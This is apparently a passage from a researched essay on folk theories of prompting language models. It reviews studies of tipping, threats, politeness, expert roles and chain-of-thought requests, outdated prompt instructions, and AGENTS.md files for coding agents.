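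The eigenprompt was a request for sarcasm and disagreement instead of the usual politeness, but it also contained assumptions about how the model worked. One instruction was to return "!!!!" if the company's policies prevented a straight answer, which assumes that the model can tell when a policy is affecting its answer and will report it. Another was to respond dismissively to irritating requests, which Gunderson interprets as assuming that the model has feelings. But that instruction could just have been a way to get a certain style, as a director might tell an actor to look bored.

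Here is how such an assumption can become a shared rule:

1. Someone sees a striking answer and asks how to get one like it.
2. They copy the whole prompt and see the tone change at once.
3. This convinces them that the prompt works, including the line about policies, which they have not tested separately.
4. They rewrite the parts about style to suit their own taste, keep the line about policies in case it matters, and post their version.
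5. The next reader finds the same line in several popular prompts and takes this as evidence that it works, though all of them copied it from one source.

Gunderson documents the requests, the copying and the rewriting, but not what individual users concluded about each line. Bookmarks don't show how many people used the prompt or agreed with its assumptions.

Software developers often keep their prompts with their code. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) examines files of standing instructions for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Because these files are part of public projects, anyone who copies a project also gets its instructions, even if they don't know why each one is there.

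### How prompts changed between 2023 and 2025

People can also revise their theories without testing them formally. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English-language prompts written to ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. All came from conversations users chose to share publicly. Language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked each label and corrected any errors.

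The share of task requests to ChatGPT that stated the action, as in "translate the text below", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. In the rest, users implied what they wanted, for instance by pasting in some code without an instruction. Polite expressions such as "please" also became rarer, appearing in 16.2% of requests and questions in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025.

Part of the first change came from longer conversations, in which people can write "try again" and rely on earlier messages. But the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

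Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users had updated their picture of the model and now trusted it to fill in what they left out. For example, someone might paste in a French letter, forget to write "translate" and get a translation anyway. The next time, they might leave the word out on purpose. ChatGPT had also improved by 2025, so people who spelled everything out in 2023 may have been right to do so.

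However, the two samples don't follow the same people. Many more people used ChatGPT in 2025, and the newcomers may have written short prompts from the start. People may also share unusually successful or entertaining conversations, which may not resemble their private ones. The trends were reversed in a small preliminary sample linked to r/ChatGPT, a forum where people discuss prompting. Users who study prompting may therefore have been learning to write more explicit prompts while others were learning to write less.

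Inferring beliefs from prompts is even harder. Someone who pastes in a paragraph and writes only "to English" may believe that the model understands what they want, as a colleague would. Or they may think of it as a search engine, which needs only keywords. These theories are nearly opposites, but they lead to the same prompt. The user may also have no new theory. Leaving words out saves effort, and if the answers are just as good, reinforcement will strengthen the habit, as it does a trainer's habit of jerking the leash.

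Dropping "please" is just as ambiguous. A user who stops writing it may have decided the model has no feelings, or may only be in a hurry, and one who still writes it may do so from habit. To find out whether beliefs had changed, researchers would need to question the same users over several years and compare their answers with their prompts.

### Too human or too mechanical

Warnings about folk theories of AI often focus on people who treat a chatbot as a person. Lin lists six misconceptions about language models, each of which contains some truth, and several of them are the opposite mistake.

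| Misconception | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Models are "just autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots" | Developers first train them to predict the next token | Further training changes the predictions, and a product can use them to search, run code or take other actions |
| Models give "the average of the internet" | The first stage of training favours common patterns | A model learns many possible continuations, and bland answers usually reflect the product's settings and later training |
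| Models just memorise their training data | They can reproduce some passages word for word | Most answers recombine patterns from many sources |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | Their weights do not change during use | The product may store information and add it to later prompts |
| Training a model to be helpful and safe only adds a removable filter to a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the original model was not neutral either |
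| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task does not prove that a model has feelings or goals, and lacking a body does not prove that it understands nothing |

The first three misconceptions are dismissive, while the fourth and sixth each have a dismissive version and one that overstates how human or capable the model is. Lin does not estimate how many people hold each one.

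Experts coined some of the dismissive slogans for narrower purposes. "Stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who criticised the size of language models, the sources of their data and the harm their text could do. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only part of the argument. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web" as an analogy with image compression. Lin argues that such phrases become folk theories when people take them out of the original argument and use them to explain everything a model does. Something similar happened to Schenkel's careful account of the wolves in one zoo.

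Dismissive theories can lead people to underestimate a product. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, a 2024 system that connected a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. A next-token predictor can't look up a gene on its own, but someone who concluded from this that GeneGPT couldn't either would have been wrong.

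Institutions can make this mistake too. Lin criticises the academic publisher SAGE for warning authors that some models may have incomplete knowledge because their training data ends in a particular year. The criticism is a little harsh, since SAGE wrote only that "some" models "might" have this problem. But the warning is incomplete, because whether a chatbot can search for newer information depends on the product, and many can. The WildChat users who pasted in links made the reverse mistake by expecting a chatbot to search when it couldn't.

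The sixth misconception is more controversial. Lin holds that current models have no unified beliefs or intentions, and would use those words only for carefully defined functions. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behavior, so he and Lin could agree about everything a model will do and still disagree about whether it believes anything.

Users can check the predictions of many everyday theories without settling that dispute. Someone who thinks a chatbot will remember a correction can start a new conversation and ask about the same thing. If the chatbot repeats the mistake, the correction has not carried over. If it gives the right answer, the product may have stored the correction, or the model may have done better on the second try.

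## Tips, threats, politeness and expert roles in prompts

Many prompts include a sentence unrelated to the task, in which the user offers the model money, threatens it, encourages it or tells it that it is a leading expert. Two folk theories support this habit. One is that a model tries harder when given a motive that would move a person. The other is that calling a model an expert makes it use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't.

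Both theories predict better answers, which researchers can test by asking many questions with and without the extra sentence. But a clear improvement would not prove either theory. If an offer of $200 makes an answer longer, the model may want the money, or it may have learned from its training text that well-paid people write more.

### How the idea of motivating a model spread

In late 2023, the programmer Theia Vogel joked online about ChatGPT asking for a tip. Another user wondered whether tipping would improve its performance, so Vogel tried it. According to eDiscovery Today's *GPT-4 is Getting Lazier* (2023), each of Vogel's requests for a piece of code came with a refusal to tip, an offer of $20 for a perfect solution or an offer of $200. Over five repeats, answers to the $200 offer were 11% longer than average.

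A long program can still be wrong, but the headline of Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* promised greater accuracy. The article also called Vogel's experiment a new study.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already tried encouragement in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. Their method, EmotionPrompt, used 11 additions to prompts, based on psychologists' theories of what motivates people. One was "This is very important to my career", and another told the model to believe in its abilities. They tested six models on 45 tasks and reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on the other. They concluded that language models understand emotional appeals and perform better because of them.

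Their detailed results are much less impressive. The table gives accuracy on the first set of 24 tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original prompt | Average with the 11 additions | Best result with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 25.3% | 22.9% | 25.5% |
| Vicuna | 44.9% | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| BLOOM | 50.3% | 46.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 | 33.5% | 36.0% | 39.5% |
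| ChatGPT | 75.2% | 76.9% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| All six | 51.7% | 52.0% | 55.2% |

On average, the additions made almost no difference, and three of the six models, including GPT-4, did worse with them. The last column is the only one in which every model improves, and there the researchers picked the best result after seeing them all. Li and colleagues took each model's reported gain from that column. But if none of the 11 additions had any effect and all 12 scores differed only by chance, at least one addition would still beat the original prompt 11 times out of 12.

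The additions did better when the prompt also included five worked examples. All six models then improved, by two points on average. On the second set of tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means a human expert's performance, the average rose from 10.2 to 10.6. Percentage gains can be misleading with scores this low. Llama 2's score rose from 0.06 to 1.56, a 26-fold increase, but was still barely better than guessing.

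Some of the additions also contained ordinary instructions. The addition that worked best on the second set mentioned the user's career but also asked the model to state its confidence and explain its main reasons. The request for reasons may have helped more than the appeal to the user's career. Used alone, the sentence about the user's career did best on the first set and poorly on the second.

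Li and colleagues also reported more truthful answers. ChatGPT's answers became more informative as well. With Vicuna, the share of truthful answers rose from 77% to 82%, but an answer can avoid being false by saying nothing, and the share of informative answers fell from 32% to 5%.

Finally, 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, and on average they gave higher marks to the answers that followed an emotional prompt. This is better evidence that such prompts can change the style of an answer. But everyone rated the same 30 pairs, so adding raters could not correct for chance variation in GPT-4's answers.

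In *Principled Instructions Are All You Need*, Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023) recommended 26 rules for writing prompts. Rule 6 was to promise a tip, rule 10 was to include the phrase "You will be penalized", and rule 16 was to give the model a role. For each rule, they chose 20 questions, collected one answer to each with the rule and one without, and had people judge the answers. They reported that the rules improved the quality of GPT-4's answers by 57.7% on average and their accuracy by 36.4%.

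With one answer per prompt, a rule's effect is hard to tell from chance. Some of the revised prompts also changed the task. In the example for a rule about avoiding bias, the plain prompt was a request for GPT-4 to explain climate change in a short paragraph. The revised prompt added a request for scientific evidence and differing viewpoints, so it naturally got a fuller answer. Bsharat and colleagues acknowledged that they used a limited selection of questions and that other raters might judge the answers differently.

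The list also contained sound advice, such as giving examples and stating requirements clearly. Someone who followed all of it would probably get better answers and might credit the tip for some of the improvement.

In May 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin endorsed the theory, telling an audience in Miami that all models, not only Google's, "tend to do better if you threaten them", for instance with physical violence. His example of a threat, *I'm going to kidnap you*, became the title of a Windows Central article. Brin described no test, and he introduced the example with "historically", so he may have had older models in mind.

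A transcript published by The Singju Post includes the conversation that led to the remark. An interviewer had asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, how many racing drivers die per mile driven. Gemini replied that this would be hard to work out, but produced an estimate after the interviewer gave it permission to make its best attempt. The interviewer then said that getting "sassy" with the model seemed to work. But permission to estimate is a useful instruction in any tone, because it makes clear that a rough answer will do.

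### A hundred answers to each question

Testing whether tone matters requires asking a model the same questions many times. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) did this at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School for *Prompting Science Report 1*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get only about 65% of these questions right.

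One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each prompt, which gave 19,800 answers per prompt and model. The researchers counted how many questions each model got right all 100 times, at least 90 times and at least 51 times.

GPT-4o did not perform significantly differently with polite and commanding prompts on any of these three measures. GPT-4o mini did better with "please" on one measure, getting a majority of its answers right on about six more questions per hundred. Tone made no significant difference on the other two.

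On some individual questions, however, the wording made a large difference. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one of the two wordings, and answered another correctly 63 points more often with the other. With 100 answers for each wording, gaps this large are not due to chance. They largely cancelled out across the 198 questions, and the researchers could not explain why a particular question favoured one wording.

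Telling the model how to format its answer mattered more. This raised the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times by about nine percentage points, and the share for GPT-4o mini by about 12. Even with this instruction, GPT-4o was right every time on only about 30% of the questions, and right most of the time on about 47%. It therefore got many questions right on some attempts and wrong on others with exactly the same prompt.

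### Rude prompts

A study later in 2025 seemed to show an advantage for rude prompts. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote each of 50 questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o, which answered 80.8% correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude.

On 50 questions, a four-point gap equals two questions. If a single question can swing by 60 points, as in the Wharton experiment, three or four such swings in the same direction would produce the whole gap. Asking the same 50 questions more often would only measure those few unusual questions more precisely.

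*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency in GPT, Gemini and Llama models. In 27 of 36 comparisons, the models were more accurate with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones. Few of these differences were statistically significant, and none of Gemini's were.

*Mind Your Tone* (2026), a separate paper with the same short title, describes a 2024 study that tested GPT-4 with prompts at eight levels of politeness. Accuracy was lowest at level 3 (73.9%) and highest at level 4 (79.1%). If the model had been responding to politeness, these neighbouring levels should have produced similar results. The particular words in each prompt probably mattered more than how polite they were.

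Scores also vary when nobody changes the prompt. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 570 questions ten times in each tone. Very polite prompts averaged 88.5% and sycophantic ones 88.6%, but the very polite runs ranged from 87.7% to 89.8% and the sycophantic runs from 88.1% to 89.3%. With only one run per tone, either could have come out ahead by more than a point.

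### Offering money to newer models

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested whether 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic respond to pay. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting the zeros in a table. In some prompts they promised the model $0.50 for each correct answer, and in others they told it there was no pay. Each model did each task 20 times under each condition.

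The models were right 68.6% of the time with the offer and 68.1% without it. Each figure is based on 3,680 answers, so an average gain of three or four points would probably have shown up. The models also had room to improve, because they solved only about a quarter of the sudokus, though they got every addition right. Telling them they were human participants in an experiment did not change their accuracy either.

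Some models did better on a particular task when offered money and others did worse, with no consistent pattern. Most of these changes were within 10 points, so they could easily be chance, unlike the 60-point swings in the Wharton experiment. If a model is right 70% of the time, two batches of 20 answers to the same prompt will often differ by 10 or 15 points.

Belotti and colleagues' experiment does not establish their explanation of the result, which is that a model always makes its maximum effort because the text of the prompt does not alter the underlying procedure. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a chain of thought without being asked, can write a longer or shorter one. Developers can adjust how much these models write, and the researchers set this to "high" where they could. A prompt might affect how much a model writes without affecting how often it is right.

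*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) similarly reports that adding a fixed emotional sentence to the start of a prompt usually changes average accuracy only slightly. It also reports that the effect depends on the task, the model and the emotion.

Incentives may matter more for other kinds of behaviour. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) notes that developers often put phrases such as "you are graded on accuracy" into a model's standing instructions, assuming that they work. The paper correctly predicted in advance that stated incentives would not affect how models sorted an inbox. In some of its other tasks, however, several models did respond, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is a reason to doubt that models ignore incentives in general.

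Orders and insults are much milder than a threat of kidnapping, so the studies of tone test Brin's claim only indirectly. But if models did better under threat because they responded to human motives, we would expect offers of money and encouragement to help too.

### Why a useless phrase seems to work

Regression to the mean can make a useless tip look effective. If a model gets a certain kind of task right 70% of the time regardless of what the user adds to the prompt, someone who offers a tip only after a failure will see the next attempt succeed 70% of the time.

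In practice some tasks are harder than others, which weakens the effect. Suppose the model gets half of the tasks right 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but most of the failures are on hard tasks, so a second try after a failure succeeds about 49% of the time. Users would probably still be impressed by a sentence that seemed to fix about half of their failures.

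A user who repeats a question to rule out luck can also be misled. If they ask one of the extreme questions from the Wharton experiment 100 times with "please" and 100 times with "I order you to", the results will differ by about 60 points. They will probably differ again if the user repeats the test. The wording does matter for this question, but the user would be wrong to expect the same wording to help with the next one.

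Three colleagues might each run this test on a different question. One finds that politeness helps, one finds that orders help and one finds no difference. Each has good evidence about their own question, and each can confidently pass on a rule that contradicts the other two. To settle the argument, they need to test more questions rather than repeat the same ones.

### Naming the model an expert

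The Markup (2024) noted that guides to prompting commonly advise users to give the model a role, such as an experienced fundraiser. Companies that make models have given the same advice. In an undated page of documentation, Anthropic calls assigning a role the most powerful way to use Claude's standing instructions and recommends it for accuracy as well as tone.

A lawyer answers legal questions better than a fundraiser does because the lawyer has studied law. Giving a language model the role of a lawyer doesn't change its weights, so the role can't add any training. But it might bring out knowledge that the model already has. The model has learned from experts' answers and from other people's mistakes, and the word "lawyer" might make the expert's answer more likely. This theory is reasonable, and it predicts that a model will do better with a suitable role than with no role.

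In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction on open models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They used 162 roles, such as software engineer, lawyer and mother, and 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects. Some prompts gave the role to the model, and others told the model it was talking to someone in that role.

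None of the roles produced significantly better results than a prompt without a role, and some produced worse results. Roles that matched the subject beat roles that didn't, as the theory predicts, but by only about 0.4 percentage points.

The researchers had started with much the same theory as the guides and had expected a larger effect. Jiaxin Pei told The Markup that before the experiment "we thought there would be a domain knowledge effect", with engineers, for example, doing better on engineering questions.

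Accuracy rose considerably when they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, which could easily encourage someone who believes in expert roles. But when they tried to choose a role in advance, most of their methods did little better than picking one at random, and with Qwen those methods did worse than random.

Trying 162 roles gives the model 162 chances to produce the right answer. If each role had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. A user who keeps trying roles until an answer looks right may therefore find one that seems to work, without learning which role to use next time.

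Zheng and colleagues tested models that are now old, and later results are more mixed. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert roles often helped or made no difference, and occasionally lowered performance. Irrelevant details in the role, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. This suggests that a role does more than call up an expert's knowledge, since the expert's name would then have no effect.

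*Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) reports that stronger models tend to benefit more from roles, while weaker ones often gain little or get worse. It also reports that a role could help one model and harm another from the same family on the same subject. Roles can therefore improve accuracy, but a user can't know whether one will help with a new model or subject without testing it.

### What a role can change

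Roles affect how models answer. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 roles and compared the results with those from 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". The models' behaviour varied more between roles than between rewordings on every set of questions, including those about facts and those about beliefs and values.

Many people give a model a role to change how it writes, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure. A nurse explaining a scan to a frightened patient and a radiologist writing to a colleague may agree on every fact and would then choose the same option on a test, but their explanations would differ in wording, length and the details they include. A user who wants the nurse's version has a good reason to ask the model to answer as a nurse.

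*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) measured both effects. On a test in which a language model marks open-ended answers out of ten, expert roles raised the scores in five of eight categories. For example, an email asking a supervisor for feedback scored 7 when the model had no role and 9 when it had a writer's role. The second version added a subject line and a list of points for the supervisor to comment on.

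However, expert roles reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions of fact, and longer descriptions of the expert reduced it more. The paper attributes the higher marks for science answers to a structured format that suited the marking model, not to new knowledge. Human readers might care less about the format. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) judges open-ended answers on several qualities instead of relying on a single overall score.

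Politeness can also affect qualities of an answer that a test of facts doesn't measure. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, judged 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses in three languages on qualities such as clarity, depth and conciseness. Tone affected the responses, but how much depended on the language and the model. Llama was the most sensitive to tone, while GPT was more robust to hostile prompts.

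A role may also help because it contains information. "You are an Irish tax accountant" specifies which country's law to apply, but so does "Apply Irish tax law". If both prompts improve the answers equally, the role was unnecessary. If the first works better, the role has contributed something more, perhaps a habit of mentioning deadlines and exemptions. Comparing the first prompt only with one that never mentions Ireland would not separate the effect of the role from the effect of naming the country.

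Someone can therefore write "You are an experienced editor" in every prompt without believing that it adds to the model's knowledge of grammar. They may just like the brisk comments they get.

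## Prompting rules that outlasted the models they worked on

The idea that wild wolves fight for the rank of alpha was wrong from the start, but some prompting rules were right when people made them and went out of date because developers changed the models. Even a rule supported by good experiments can be bad advice a few years later.

### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known example is the phrase "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave questions to a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and began its answer with that phrase. After the model wrote out some reasoning, they used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table compares the model's accuracy with and without the phrase.

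| Test | What the model has to do | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Solve arithmetic word problems with several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | Solve more varied mathematics word problems | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Last letters | Join the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Coin flip | Work out whether a coin is still heads up after four chances to flip it | 12.8% | 91.4% |
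| AddSub | Solve easy arithmetic word problems | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about everyday matters | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Random sampling cannot explain the gains, because the software always chose the most likely token. But part of the gain on coin flips came from how the researchers asked for the final answer. With different wording for that request, the model scored 53.8% without the phrase and 87.8% with it. The change in wording made little difference to the MultiArith gain. Google's PaLM model also improved by similar amounts on the first two tests.

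The phrase helped with problems that take several steps. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a school has left after buying 14 boxes of 12 and giving five pencils to each of its 30 pupils. If the model answers at once, it has to produce "18" without any working. If it first writes that 14 × 12 = 168 and 30 × 5 = 150, both numbers are in the text it is responding to, and it only has to subtract. The phrase adds little on easy problems because they have few intermediate results to write down.

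*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) traces the effect of "let's think step by step" to patterns in the models' training text. People who write phrases like this usually go on to show their working, and text that includes the working more often ends in a correct answer. On this account, the phrase worked by making such text more likely, not by persuading the model to make an effort.

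Developers then built the habit into the models, so users no longer need to ask for it. Holtzman and Tan describe how the discovery led to new training methods and to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A chain of thought may not be a true account of how the model reached its answer, but writing one does improve results on hard problems. The theory behind the phrase has therefore held up much better than the theory behind the alpha roll.

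After testing polite and commanding prompts at Wharton, Meincke and colleagues measured how much models still benefited from being asked to reason step by step. Their second report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), found that the request generally raised the average accuracy of models without built-in reasoning by a small amount, but also caused occasional mistakes on questions they would otherwise have got right. It did little for the many recent models that already wrote out some steps by default. Reasoning models took significantly longer to answer when given the request, with little or no gain in accuracy.

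Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, describes asking for a chain of thought as a fallback for when a model's built-in reasoning is off. Developers cannot turn that reasoning off on several of Anthropic's newest models, and they control how much the model reasons mainly through a setting called effort. When Anthropic told Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating, the model still reasoned at effort settings of medium and above. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* likewise tells developers that they don't need to ask the model to "think harder" when they use its "pro" mode.

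The old habit of asking a model to show its reasoning can even backfire. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, telling that model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer can trigger a refusal, because the company tries to stop people from extracting the reasoning. Developers can have refused requests sent automatically to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so someone who still asks for the reasoning may get the older model's answer without noticing.

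### What happened when Anthropic removed old instructions

Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, an article for Anthropic's customers, explains that prompts accumulate instructions meant to patch the weaknesses of particular models. Martin tested the effect of leaving them in place. Starting from a clean prompt for a customer-support test, Anthropic made six versions and planted one fault in each:

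- a setting that newer models no longer accept
- two contradictory rules about refunds
- an instruction to reason in a scratchpad
- "verify twice"
- "be maximally thorough"
- a compulsory six-step procedure

Anthropic ran all six on Claude Opus 4.8 and on the newer Opus 5.5, then cleaned them up with an automated tool and reran them on Opus 5.5. On average, the clean-up cut costs by 9% and raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

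Martin gives three reasons for the gain in accuracy. The retired setting had caused the system to reject some requests outright. The contradictory rules had led the model to withhold four refunds that were due. The scratchpad had interfered with the model's own reasoning, so on three tickets the model wrote the command for an action inside its reasoning and never carried it out.

The instructions to verify and to be thorough mostly wasted money. Opus 5 looked up the order a second time for every refund when told to "verify twice", and ran dozens of unnecessary searches when told to "be maximally thorough".

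The experiment shows that leftover instructions can do harm, but not that they once helped. Martin reports no run of Opus 4.8 with the clean prompt, and contradictory refund rules were presumably never a good idea. Anthropic planted the faults, so the test also doesn't show how common they are in real prompts.

### Capitals, "critical" and "you must"

Developers often put their most important instructions in capitals or add words such as "critical", and companies that make models have encouraged this. *Using GPT-4.1*, OpenAI's guide to an April 2025 model without built-in reasoning, recommended three reminders for anyone using the model as an agent that runs commands and takes other actions on its own. The first was to keep going until the problem was solved, and the second was to look things up instead of guessing. The third began "You MUST plan extensively before each function call", meaning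 each request to use a tool.

OpenAI reported that the three reminders raised the model's score on a set of real software bugs by nearly 20%, and that asking for explicit planning raised it by 4%. The guide also included a more forceful sample prompt, which said that the model's solution "must be perfect" and, in all capitals, that it could solve the problem without the internet.

These figures are evidence for telling GPT-4.1 to persist and plan, but they don't isolate the effect of the capitals, because OpenAI did not report a comparison between "You MUST plan" and "Plan".

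The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports that the planning reminder reappeared in OpenAI's advice for that model. The reminder was meant for a mode in which the model does no separate reasoning, where it was still useful. If a developer later turns reasoning on, the reminder may become unnecessary even though the model's name is the same.

OpenAI changed its advice for the next models. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt, because "earlier models needed more help staying on track". Such instructions may now distract the model, limit the approaches it considers or make its answers mechanical. The guide advises developers to use words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" only for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI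 recommends starting again with the smallest prompt that does the job.

OpenAI has not entirely dropped the style. One sample instruction for GPT-5.5 begins "You must always start with an intermediary update", though the update is only meant to tell users that work has begun.

Anthropic's advice changed in much the same way. In a guide to its Claude 4 models, the company suggested telling them "Don't hold back. Give it your all." to encourage better web page design. In its current guide, it recommends cutting back on prompts meant to stop a model from being lazy and toning down aggressive language, for example by replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

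Anthropic explains the change by saying that developers wrote forceful instructions because some earlier models did not use their tools often enough. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to standing instructions, so the same words can make them use a tool when they don't need it. For example, a support chatbot with the instruction "ALWAYS search the help pages before answering" might run a search when a customer writes only "thanks". This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's guide gives no measurements of how the capitals affected either generation of models.

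### Advice that changes back

There is some evidence that newer models need fewer instructions. OpenAI reports that trimming GPT-5.6's standing instructions raised its scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut costs by 33 to 67%, though it presents these figures only as a rough guide. Its recommended changes include deleting examples, cutting repeated instructions and simplifying tool descriptions, so the overall result doesn't show how much each one contributes.

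But some discarded instructions have become useful again. OpenAI's first reminder for GPT-4.1 was to keep working until it had solved the problem. GPT-5.6 was already persistent, and OpenAI advised developers to define which actions it could take without approval. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop and ask a question, so OpenAI again offers a prompt, in *Using GPT-6*, telling the model to persist until it reaches the user's goal. Developers who deleted the reminder for GPT-5.6 might have to put it back for GPT-6.

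Advice can also vary between models from the same company. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to check its work, saying this "catches errors reliably". But it tells developers to remove such requests for Opus 5 because that model already checks its work well. Martin lists "double-check your work" among the instructions that waste money on Anthropic's most advanced models. Yet for long tasks, Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check its work at regular intervals.

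These recommendations may all be right, since checking several hours of programming against a specification is very different from looking up the same refund twice. But a developer who reads only one of the pages could infer a general rule that another page contradicts.

### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and test its work. Many software projects include a file of instructions, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent receives at the start of every session. The file typically describes how the project is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one, according to a count cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). Companies that make agents recommend these files, and several agents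 have a command that makes the model write one.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, attempted each task once without a file, once with a file written by a model and once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if its code passed a set of tests. The table gives averages across the four agents.

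| | No file | File written by a model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Extra cost compared with no file | – | 23% | 19% |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference to the success rate compared with no file. Developers' files did beat model-written ones by about four points, a statistically significant gap. On 300 other tasks, from better-known projects that had no such files of their own, model-written files raised costs by 20% and left the success rate almost unchanged.

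The agents acted on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than once in a hundred tasks otherwise. With a file present, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. This extra work raised the cost but seldom turned a failure into a success.

Most of the instruction files included a project overview, which agent makers often recommend, but the overviews did not help the agents reach the relevant code sooner. One model spent time looking for the instruction file and rereading it, although the file's contents were already in the prompt.

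When Gloaguen and colleagues removed all the other documentation from the projects, the files written by models did help, raising success by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents they tested this way. This suggests that such files mostly repeat what an agent could read elsewhere. It may also explain why some developers are convinced the files work, since many small projects have little other documentation.

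Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models. Claude Code completed 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex completed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The test used only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, with three attempts at each, and Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. The result is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with the larger study.

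Khatri also looked at why some attempts narrowly failed. In one, the agent had to renew a login credential before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. A list of the project's conventions would not have corrected this design mistake.

One file did save time. It contained a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished in an average of 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the experiment instead of predicting it.

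Studies disagree about whether instruction files save or waste resources. Khatri reports that Lulla and colleagues found that the files reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. The contents of the files may explain some of the disagreement. A warning about slow tests saves time, while an instruction to test everything uses more. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the testing advice from model-written files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16% on one set of tasks and 21% on the other, with no significant change in its success rate.

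These experiments do not show that instruction files as a whole once helped and no longer do, because nobody ran the same tests on earlier agents. They also measured only whether the code worked. An instruction file is a sensible place to ask for other things a team may want, such as a naming convention for functions.

The files can, however, preserve individual rules that have expired. An instruction written to fix a fault in a 2025 model stays in the project, and every later model used there receives it. Anthropic warns that "skills" (reusable instructions for particular kinds of task) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its predecessors but is also more sensitive to what these files contain. An unclear or conflicting instruction that an earlier model might have ignored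 can make Astra stop work early, so OpenAI "strongly" recommends auditing the files.

### Why nobody deletes them

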